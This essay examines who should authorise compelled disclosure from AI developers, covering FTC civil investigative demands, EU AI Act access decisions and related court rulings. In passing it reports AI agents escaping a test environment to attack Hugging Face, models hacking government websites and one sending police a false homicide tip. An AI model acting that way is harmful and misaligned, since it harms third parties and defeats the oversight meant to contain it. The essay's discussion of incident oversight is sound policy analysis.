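# Who Should Authorise Compelled Disclosure from AI Developers

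## What can be demanded, and what an authorising body decides

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to produce documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each order ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC did not need a judge's permission to send the orders.

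Both orders are examples of compelled disclosure, which means handing information to a public body because the law requires it, with a penalty for refusal. The FTC used a civil investigative demand, a written order for documents or testimony that a US agency or attorney general can issue before any lawsuit and enforce in court. The authorising body is the person or institution that must approve such an order before it binds the company. Depending on the legal system, this may be an official of the agency that wants the information, a minister, a judge, an independent commissioner, or a minister followed by a commissioner.

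Powers of this kind over AI developers are recent. Governments mostly lacked them in 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) called for registration and reporting requirements that would let regulators see how companies build the most capable models. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). This is a standing duty, meaning a statutory duty to report regularly or after an event, without an individual order. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according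 to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Compelled, volunteered and published information

Developers already give outsiders a good deal of information and access without an order. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of models and datasets. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from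 exceptions it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and it may be one, but OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the material, and could have refused access altogether.

Regulators have depended on the same goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies told the Commission about their July safety incidents before announcing them, and officials were still considering whether to follow up more formally, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.

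For some AI systems, according to Mondaq, the AI Office may send a "simple" request that the company is free to ignore, although a misleading reply can bring a fine. Because refusal carries no penalty, a simple request is not compelled disclosure, whereas a request that the AI Office issues by formal decision is.

Publication reaches everyone, and a company that publishes by choice also chooses what to leave out. Forlini noted that OpenAI's 37-page account of the July attack omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Laws can also compel publication, and EU rules require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But a confidential report to a regulator can include detail that would be dangerous or commercially ruinous to publish. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports, sent through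 secure channels, for regulators and trusted third parties.

### Weights, training details and incident data

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Developing a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying the files costs almost nothing.

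That imbalance is why a leak would be so serious. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief would get the model's capabilities without doing any of the research, and could strip out its safeguards and redistribute it at scale. Nobody could recall the copies. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A copy on a government server would give attackers another target. None of this applies to models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone, including an agency, can already download.

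Withholding weights also limits what outside testers can learn. Testers with black-box access can only send a model questions and read the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust the results of such testing. No sample of questions can efficiently cover everything a user might type, and the method has proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). White-box access, which lets testers examine the weights and the model's internal activity, partly overcomes these limits. The agency would not necessarily need its own copy of the weights to allow this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies access by what an assessor can examine, and an assessor could examine the weights on the developer's machines.

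Training details cover the data, computing power, methods, code and design a developer used to make a model. They are held in datasets, code repositories and internal documents. They are more likely to help rival developers, and states with the money and chips to train their own models, than someone who only wants to run the existing one. Charnock and colleagues, who study the models developers use for their own research, warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power can expose its strategy or reveal a new training run well before release. News of a large shift towards internal use might also push competitors to speed up. A description of safeguards, if it spread, could help attackers get round them.

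If developers don't disclose training details, regulators struggle to trace which models derive from which, and so to follow a flaw from one model to its successors. Copyright holders also cannot tell whether a developer used their work. The AI Office's August requests included letters to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not joined its informal compliance talks.

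Incident data are records of a safety or security failure involving a model, such as logs, internal reports and messages. Victims may badly need them. After the July attack, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems but still did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it for a week.

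Regulators usually have less access to evidence than the victim does. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs and prompts, and the company that built the model can test whether someone poisoned the training data. The outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause with much lower confidence. Regulators also have little time, because some of the most direct evidence, such as the exact text the model was processing when it failed, is lost unless someone saves it, and an unannounced update by the provider can make the failure impossible to reproduce.

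Incident data can also do harm if the wrong people get it. It may contain a working method of attack or customers' conversations. One of the July agents found Hugging Face login credentials, so transcripts of incidents like that one may contain usable passwords. The argument for compelling disclosure despite these risks is that defenders otherwise learn only what a company chooses to tell them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) accordingly pairs reporting regimes for AI-enabled attacks with liability protection for developers who report.

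### The steps of an order

An order for any of this material passes through eight steps: request, legal test, approval, service, challenge, handover, storage and later review. If a regulator wants the logs of an incident, an official first writes down what the regulator wants, from whom and why. Under EU law, requests to providers of general-purpose models must at least state the legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The official must then show that the request meets the statute's legal test. For those EU requests, the material must be necessary to demonstrate compliance with particular articles of the AI Act.

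Approval turns the request into an obligation. Under prior approval, someone other than the requester decides whether to approve the demand before it reaches the company. If the body that wants the information makes that decision itself, the demand is a self-authorised order. Once the demand is served, meaning formally delivered, the company can comply or challenge it by objecting to the agency or going to court. A court challenge may be the first time any outsider examines a self-authorised order, and it happens only if the company thinks it is worth the expense.

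Handover can mean sending copies or letting officials read the files on the company's premises. If the material may become evidence, investigators need a digital fingerprint of each file and a record of everyone who handled it, so a court can check that nobody altered the files. The agency may store the material for years after the inquiry closes. Later review is examination by a court, tribunal or inspector after the agency has served or carried out the demand. It is the only step at which an outsider can compare how the agency stored the material with what it promised.

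Compelled disclosure does not always follow this sequence. An emergency rule may let officials act first and seek approval afterwards. A standing duty requires no individual request or approval, because the legislature has already decided that every company the statute covers must disclose.

### The four questions

Whoever approves a demand must decide whether there is a legal power to make it, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether the recipient will keep the information safe. The nearest thing to an international statement of these tests is the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022), which the organisation's 38 member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, adopted together with the EU. The declaration covers personal data that governments seek for law enforcement and national security, so it could apply directly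 to customers' conversations in an incident log, but it applies to model weights only by analogy.

A statute gives a particular body legal power over particular companies for particular purposes, and a demand outside those limits fails even if the information would be useful. For example, an AI Office request for documents unrelated to the AI Act would fail.

A demand is necessary only if other evidence would not be enough. If deployment logs would explain an incident, the regulator does not need the weights. An approver needs some understanding of what each kind of evidence can reveal to judge this, and the technical literature can help. For example, an agency looking for a hidden backdoor has a much better argument for examining a model's internals than one checking whether a chatbot gives bad financial advice.

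A demand can be necessary and still disproportionate. Proportionality depends on how what the agency stands to learn compares with the damage the disclosure might do, including the chance that nobody could ever recall leaked weights. The OECD declaration likewise sets stricter approval requirements for more serious interference. These may include approval by a judge or by an impartial authority outside the courts.

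The easiest question to skip is how the agency will keep the data safe, because nothing has been handed over yet. Under the declaration's standard, only authorised staff may handle the data, it must be physically and technically protected, and it may be kept no longer than the law allows. When journalists asked how the European Commission would secure any access to OpenAI's cyber model, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, The Decoder reported. The Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would get access. An authorising body could refuse to approve a demand until the agency had settled who would receive the data and how it would be protected.

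### Who might approve

The agency that wants the information can approve its own demands, through a senior official, a board or a formal decision of the institution. The AI Office's requests to model providers are approved this way. The people who decide often know the inquiry best.

A minister or president, who answers to a parliament or to voters, can decide instead. Intelligence law has long used this model, in which an agency prepares the case and a minister signs. In the United Kingdom, for example, a Secretary of State used to authorise bulk interception of communications.

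A judge can decide the agency's application, often in an *ex parte* hearing, where only the agency appears. Canada's Federal Court does this when it issues warrants to the country's security intelligence service. Forcese, in *Judicial and Quasi-judicial Control and Scrutiny*, calls this control and distinguishes it from scrutiny, in which courts examine government decisions in ordinary judicial review. The same court can do both at different stages of an order.

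A tribunal or independent commissioner is a specialist outside the ordinary courts. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner decides whether a minister's written reasons for authorising certain intelligence activities are reasonable. The activity cannot begin without the commissioner's approval, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Mandate* (2024). This is a form of double approval, which requires the approval of both a minister or senior official and an independent judge or commissioner.

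### Executive, judicial and quasi-judicial approval

Lawyers sort these candidates into three groups. Approval is executive when the government, or someone who takes instructions from it, makes the decision. It is judicial when an independent judge applies the law under court procedure. It is quasi-judicial when a person or body outside the courts works much as a judge does. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, which applies legal tests to facts and writes binding decisions, describes its own function as quasi-judicial.

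An official title does not settle which group a decision-maker belongs to. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on whether public prosecutors count as a "judicial authority" able to issue a European arrest warrant. According to a summary from the Council of the EU, a prosecutor general whose legal position guaranteed independence from the executive did count, but prosecutors at risk of receiving instructions from the executive did not. Fair Trials, a legal charity, explains that the court divides judicial independence into external and internal aspects. External independence means that a court takes orders from nobody, and internal independence means that it keeps an equal distance from the parties and their interests.

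In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) held that approval by a judge was an important safeguard but not a "necessary requirement". It did require the authorising body to be independent of the executive and informed of the purpose of the interception. The court faulted the British system partly because a Secretary of State had authorised the interception. Both rulings concern people's liberty or private communications, so neither sets a standard for demands on AI companies, for which a court might well accept weaker safeguards.

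The same test of independence applies to agencies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that seems to be aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A court would look at this sort of connection if the FTC's independence were disputed, though it doesn't prove anything about how the agency reached any decision. Procedure matters too. Even if the person authorising a demand is as independent of government as a judge, a company or a later reviewer would find the decision hard to test if that person heard only the agency, gave no reasons and kept no record.

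## Demands issued by US consumer-protection agencies

The FTC sent its October orders under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1, a power Congress gave it in 1980. The section covers every stage of a civil investigative demand, from the decision to issue one to the punishment for disobeying a judge. The FTC authorises these demands itself, and a federal court becomes involved only if someone resists.

### From resolution to court order

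Before the FTC issues a demand, its five-seat Commission must vote for a resolution authorising the use of compulsory powers. One commissioner must then sign the demand and cannot delegate this to staff. Both approvals come from inside the agency, unlike the double approval Canada uses for some intelligence work.

Under Section 20 of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission needs only "reason to believe" that someone may hold information relevant to unfair or deceptive business practices, or to antitrust violations, to demand it. It doesn't have to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing, so it can send demands to a developer's suppliers or outside testers. The section contains no test of necessity or proportionality, so a commissioner can sign a demand for complete logs without considering whether a summary would be enough.

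Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff typically had to seek a resolution from the Commission before sending demands, according to the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*. On 21 November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a single resolution covering all nonpublic investigations of products and services that use AI or claim to use it. It lasts ten years, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC authorizes use of compulsory process in artificial intelligence investigations* (2023). The FTC's announcement, reprinted by the New Hampshire Banking Department as *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* (2023), said the resolution would speed up demands and that the Commission would still determine when to issue them. But for any investigation the resolution covers, the only further approval the statute requires is one commissioner's signature.

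Three commissioners voted for the resolution: Lina Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. All three had left by the end of March 2025, but the resolution runs until November 2033 unless a later Commission withdraws it. If the October demands relied on it, the only collective vote behind them was cast by commissioners who had since left and could not have known which companies or incidents would be involved.

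The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. It must describe each class of documents clearly enough for the company to find them, set a reasonable deadline, and name a custodian, the FTC official who will receive the material. An investigator can serve it by handing it to an executive, leaving it at the company's main office or sending it by registered mail. The FTC can also serve companies abroad, so its demands can extend to foreign developers. The person who responds for the company must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers.

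A company that objects must petition the Commission to change or cancel the demand within 20 days of service, or before the compliance deadline if that comes sooner, unless an investigator named in the demand allows more time in writing. Without an extension, the last possible day to challenge a demand served on 14 October would have been 3 November. While the petition is pending, the time to comply is suspended for the disputed parts, but the company must still comply with the rest. The main weakness of this process is that the Commission hears objections to its own demands.

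If the company still refuses, the FTC cannot punish it and must petition a federal district court to enforce the demand. The company can contest the demand there, and it can be held in contempt of court only if it disobeys the judge's final order, which it can appeal first.

Under the statute, the company normally makes documents available for inspection and copying at its principal place of business, although the two sides can agree on another location. The custodian is responsible for how the FTC uses the material and for returning it, and a company can ask a court to enforce those duties. Congress wrote these rules with paper in mind. The definition of documentary material lists books, records, reports, communications and charts, and a court might have to decide whether it covers a file of model weights. If it does, the FTC could inspect the weights on the developer's premises without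 making a copy, but the section also gives the agency a right to copy what it demands.

### The October 2026 demands

Most of what the public knows about the October demands comes from one unnamed person quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had issued the subpoenas but would not discuss the investigation, which began in the summer. According to Curi's source, the FTC also wants marketing materials, plans to make top executives testify and will later send demands to other AI organisations.

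Executives who testify under this power do so under oath, with only their lawyer, the FTC official and a stenographer allowed in the room. The lawyer may object on grounds of legal right or privilege but may not otherwise interrupt. CBS News wrote that the companies might have to testify before Congress, which would be a different procedure.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" and that no statement from Anthropic had appeared in the press by 17 October. Neither company had to say publicly whether it would petition the Commission.

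Many of the incidents behind the demands did not involve consumers in the ordinary sense. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Engadget listed OpenAI models that hacked government websites, Anthropic models that tried to get into such sites, and one Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The FTC has no general power over AI safety. Its investigation concerns possible violations of consumer-protection law, which may explain its interest in marketing materials and privacy policies. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed they didn't, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived them.

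A safety incident is only indirectly relevant to consumer protection. An FTC investigator can ask whether a company described its testing honestly. But an investigator who mainly wants to know how an agent escaped its test environment, so that other developers can prevent the same thing, is using consumer-protection powers to do a safety regulator's work. Whoever signs the demand decides how loosely it can relate to consumer protection, and a judge considers the question only if the company objects.

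### What the Constitution requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search an office. The Supreme Court has long applied a much looser standard to agencies' demands for documents. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records that would show whether they were obeying wage and hours law. They argued that officials could not conduct a general search of their papers without first charging them. The Court ruled that the agency did not need the probable cause required for a warrant, because nobody had entered the publishers' premises or seized anything, and the publishers could object in court before handing over any records.

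The FTC won the next important case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to check that a company is following the law. A demand is reasonable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

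These conditions cover the agency's legal power and, loosely, the relevance of its demand, which are only some of the things a good authoriser should check. The agency doesn't have to show that it has no less intrusive way to learn the same thing, and the conditions barely address what happens if the material leaks. Companies can also argue that a demand is too burdensome, but courts have generally expected them to show serious disruption to their normal business. Copying a file of model weights would cause almost no disruption, even though a leak of that file could be the most damaging outcome.

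The firmest limit is that a recipient must be able to contest a demand before being penalised for refusing it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule under which hotel owners could be jailed for up to six months for refusing to show police their guest registers on request. The Court held that owners must first have a chance to take the demand to a neutral decision-maker. It made an exception for closely regulated industries, of which it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. AI development is not on that list, though a government might argue that it should be if a licensing law is passed.

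FTC demands meet the *Patel* standard because no penalty follows until a district judge has ruled. The petition to the Commission probably would not meet it alone, since the Commission is hardly neutral about its own demand. In *Patel*, the Court also accepted that police who reasonably suspected tampering could guard a hotel register until the hearing. A rule for AI incidents in which evidence may disappear could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs immediately, but to hand them over only after any objection is decided.

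### Commissioners the president can dismiss

For 90 years one reply to concerns about self-authorised FTC demands was that the commissioners had some independence from the president. Each served a seven-year term, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the protection from removal was unconstitutional.

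Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases against them, and sues on behalf of the United States. The majority considered all of this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. An FTC demand is now clearly approved by the executive rather than by a judge, since the president can remove a commissioner who declines to sign it.

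The majority argued that this improves accountability because, if one elected person controls the agency, voters know whom to blame when it uses its power badly. That argument has some force for decisions the public can see, such as a new rule or a lawsuit, but much less for a nonpublic investigation of one company, which voters may never hear about. It is also weaker when the president is in a second term and will not face voters again.

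The ruling also brings the FTC closer to the rest of the administration's AI policy. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, co-chairs the White House AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Curi, the task force responded to Anthropic's use of government systems by announcing an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. Ferguson therefore helps lead both a body that tells companies to report incidents and an agency that can demand their records of those incidents. This may help the government coordinate, but an outsider would struggle to tell which role had prompted a particular demand.

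Congress could restore some of the Federal Trade Commission's lost independence from the president, though not through for-cause removal protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for agency action, or supermajority votes that would need support from the minority party. Applied to compulsory powers, a supermajority rule could stop the president's party from passing resolutions alone, but only if minority members were there to vote, and the dismissals of March 2025 left none. A quorum rule would prevent action when too many seats were empty, but the agency would then be unable to investigate anything.

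The Court recalled an earlier distinction between the power to sue and powers that are merely "investigative and informative", so Congress might still be able to limit the president's power to dismiss members of a body that only collects information. It is doubtful that this would extend to a body whose approval binds private companies, because the majority treats enforcing a statute against private parties as executive power. Federal judges do not raise this problem because no president can dismiss them.

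### Demands as retaliation

The best-documented case of this route going wrong began in May 2025, two months after the dismissals, when the FTC demanded records from Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the US media. Media Matters had reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was showing companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and X had sued it. The FTC's demand was part of an investigation into alleged censorship by technology platforms and advertising boycotts.

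The demand covered far more than that article. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, it included all Media Matters' communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. It also covered the group's studies of online advertising, with the data and code needed to reproduce them, and its regular financial statements and budgets. No one outside the FTC had to review its need for a small publisher's budgets before it served the demand.

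Media Matters sued in June 2025 instead of waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand. It argued that the agency was punishing it for its journalism, which the First Amendment forbids. In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that it was likely to win and blocked the demand while the case continued. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), Ferguson and others had said publicly that the investigation was aimed at "progressives" and "leftists". The ACLU filed a brief supporting Media Matters, so its account is partisan, but two of three appeal judges also declined to lift the block in October. The third, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* (Today's General Counsel).

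The appeal court heard full arguments on 13 April 2026. A week later the FTC told the court that it had withdrawn the demand. On 4 May the court dismissed the appeal, and Media Matters announced a settlement in which the FTC promised never to issue it a substantially similar demand (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). Media Matters' president wrote in *Fight, Don't Fold*, published in The National Memo, that the agency had also confirmed in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation.

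The dispute ended well for the recipient, but it took about a year, and the settlement came before the appeal court could rule on whether the demand was lawful. Another organisation may therefore have to fight the same question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, also accuses the FTC of retaliation. The FTC also withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, then argued that the company had shown no irreparable harm, according to *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe* (Perlman, 2026). An agency can avoid a ruling that would limit its later demands by withdrawing a demand that a court looks likely to reject.

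The FTC also argued that no court could consider Media Matters' constitutional claim until the agency chose to enforce the demand. If that were right, the FTC could have left the demand in place for years without defending it in court. Judge Sooknanan rejected the argument. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency subpoena and almost never block one before the agency tries to enforce it.

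An AI developer that criticised government policy could also bring a retaliation claim, but it would need evidence of motive. Officials' public statements supplied much of that evidence in Media Matters' case. Retaliation would be harder to prove against a commissioner who said nothing in public. Requiring a judge's prior approval would not completely solve this problem, because an agency could leave its real motive out of the application. It would, however, mean that someone independent asked for a reason before the demand arrived.

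### Demands by state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection laws and can issue similar demands. Most are elected, so voters can remove one who abuses the power, but voters can also reward one who pursues a popular but badly founded investigation. Stanciuc noted that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. Several attorneys general could therefore demand the same developer's records at once. These demands are separate from the reporting duties in state laws on frontier AI.

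Media Matters had faced this kind of demand before the FTC became involved. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation on 20 November 2023, the day X sued. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), he called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization", urged other states to investigate it and issued a sweeping civil investigative demand. Missouri opened its own investigation. Federal courts in Washington temporarily blocked both, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against Texas in May 2025.

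Recipients of state demands have since gained a clearer way to challenge them in federal court. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded 28 categories of documents from First Choice, a religious organisation that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The documents included the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. His office had received no public complaints about the group. First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline, but the lower courts held that it had suffered no injury because no state court had yet ordered it to comply.

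The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that a state attorney general's demand for donors' names harmed First Choice as soon as it arrived, because donors who feared exposure might stop giving. The harm would last until the state withdrew the demand, and the attorney general's offer to keep the names confidential did not change the result. The Court decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead, and left open whether the demand was unconstitutional.

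How much the decision helps AI developers depends on what they want to protect. The law firm King & Spalding, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), considers it most useful where a demand burdens speech, association or other federally protected rights. A demand for a company's internal messages about its political lobbying might qualify, but a demand for training code probably would not, because the company would be objecting to a loss of trade secrets that would happen only after a court enforced the demand.

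The position is less certain still for FTC demands. The Court kept two older decisions, one from a 1927 case involving the FTC, under which recipients of federal demands normally have to wait for the agency to enforce them before challenging them. It distinguished those cases because their plaintiffs claimed no harm from the demand alone. *First Choice* also rested partly on a statute that lets people sue state officials, which does not cover the FTC. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reported on 1 May that Media Matters argued the ruling supported its case anyway, but the appeal ended three days later without a decision on the point.

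### The case for letting the agency decide

The first argument for letting the agency issue demands without applying to a judge is speed, since incident evidence can disappear quickly. But the FTC began its investigation in the summer and sent the demands in mid-October, and none of that time was spent waiting for judicial approval. A judge who needed a few days to read an application would have added little to the delay, particularly if the companies had to preserve their records in the meantime.

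The argument from expertise is better. FTC lawyers investigate deceptive marketing and privacy failures, and they know which internal documents tend to show what a company knew. A generalist judge reading a 50-page demand might approve it because it looked professional. But knowing consumer law doesn't help anyone judge whether deployment logs would explain an incident as well as access to the model itself, and the statute doesn't require a commissioner to get technical advice on that question before signing a demand.

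The strongest defence of letting the FTC issue demands without a judge's prior approval is that a company loses nothing irreversible until a judge has heard its objections. It can read the demand, negotiate a narrower one and make the FTC justify it in open court. By contrast, the recipient of a secret FBI demand may be barred from revealing that it exists. The prospect of defending a demand in court may also lead FTC staff to draft it carefully, even in cases that never reach a judge.

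This protection works only for recipients who use it. Large developers can afford lawyers, but they may be reluctant to object because they deal with the government on many other matters and a public refusal to hand over safety records would look bad. If courts rarely reject demands, most demands may be sound or the *Morton Salt* test may be too easy to meet, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The statute gives the right to petition to whoever receives the demand, so if the FTC asks an outside tester for a developer's transcripts, the tester decides whether to object. Customers whose conversations appear in those transcripts have no right under the section to be told about the demand or to contest it.

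## Decisions of the European Commission under the AI Act

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information through its AI Office from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission approves its own demands, as the FTC does, but it can also fine a company that refuses, while the FTC has to ask a court to enforce its demand. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

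In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes informal talks with providers as its preferred first step, and formal powers as an option where the talks are not enough.

### Requests for information

The European Commission's *Article 91* gives the official text of the power to request information. Without having to suspect a breach, the Commission can ask for the documents the Act already requires a provider to draw up and any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance.

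Nobody outside the Commission has to agree to the request or even hear about it. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The article mentions proportionality only where the request comes from the Scientific Panel. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The article does not instruct the official who signs an ordinary request to consider proportionality, but EU courts apply it to everything the Commission does, so a provider could still raise it in a lawsuit.

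The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

Calling an Article 91 letter a "simple request" could mislead a company's lawyers. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request without penalty, and the same is true of simple requests about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Article 91 has no such category, and the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under it, so a provider could not safely treat the letter as optional. The title could also delay judicial review. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul only acts that have binding legal effects, so if the Commission argued successfully that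 a "simple" request had none, the provider would have to wait for a fine before a court could review the request.

### Evaluations of a model

An evaluation goes further than a request for information because the Commission's staff or experts test the model themselves. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the Scientific Panel sends it a "qualified alert", but it needs neither an alert nor a prior request for information to do so.

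The AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, on an evaluation. This is the closest the Act comes to outside approval, but the office can go ahead even if the Board disagrees. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. Any consultation before then would have to happen in writing or at an extra meeting.

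A Commission request for access to a model must contain much the same details as a request for information. It must also give reasons, which Article 91 does not expressly require for information requests.

### What an access decision can require

The European Commission wrote the detailed rules on its own access, with the backing of a committee of member-state officials. These rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August. Under Article 2, each demand for access needs a formal decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit.

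The access covered by a Commission decision can include the model's API (the interface through which other software uses it), its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. It can also set minimum response speeds, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These powers would give evaluators the white-box access that outside testers usually lack.

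The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a provider has to open only what is necessary to achieve them. These are legal limits, but the Commission itself judges whether its demand meets them. If it asked for a model's weights only to check whether a chatbot refused dangerous questions, the provider could reply that API access was enough, but would then have to persuade the Commission or go to court.

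The regulation leaves open who holds the weights during an evaluation. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. If it ran a closed model there, the weights might have to leave the developer's servers. The access decision must specify the conditions of access, so it could rule this out. The Commission must assess an outside expert's information security before appointing them. The regulation doesn't require a similar assessment of the Commission's own systems before it demands access, although the Commission has a general duty of confidentiality and cybersecurity under the AI Act.

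Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could read the evaluators' prompts, learn which weaknesses they were looking for, and fix only those.

But access logs also show who opened a file of weights and whether anyone copied it. If the provider turned them off and later suspected a leak, it could not show whether the evaluators or its own staff were responsible. A court would also have no independent record of whether the evaluators had kept to the terms of the decision. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a substitute log. A third party could keep a sealed log for a court to open in a dispute, or the provider could hide the prompts but still record who accessed the weights. Because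 the regulation limits the power to what is necessary, a provider could argue for either arrangement.

### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them from a list that it draws up after an open call, through public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. Panel members can therefore send the alert that leads to an evaluation and then carry out that evaluation. This may be hard to avoid because few people are qualified to test these models, but an expert who raised an alarm has some stake in confirming it.

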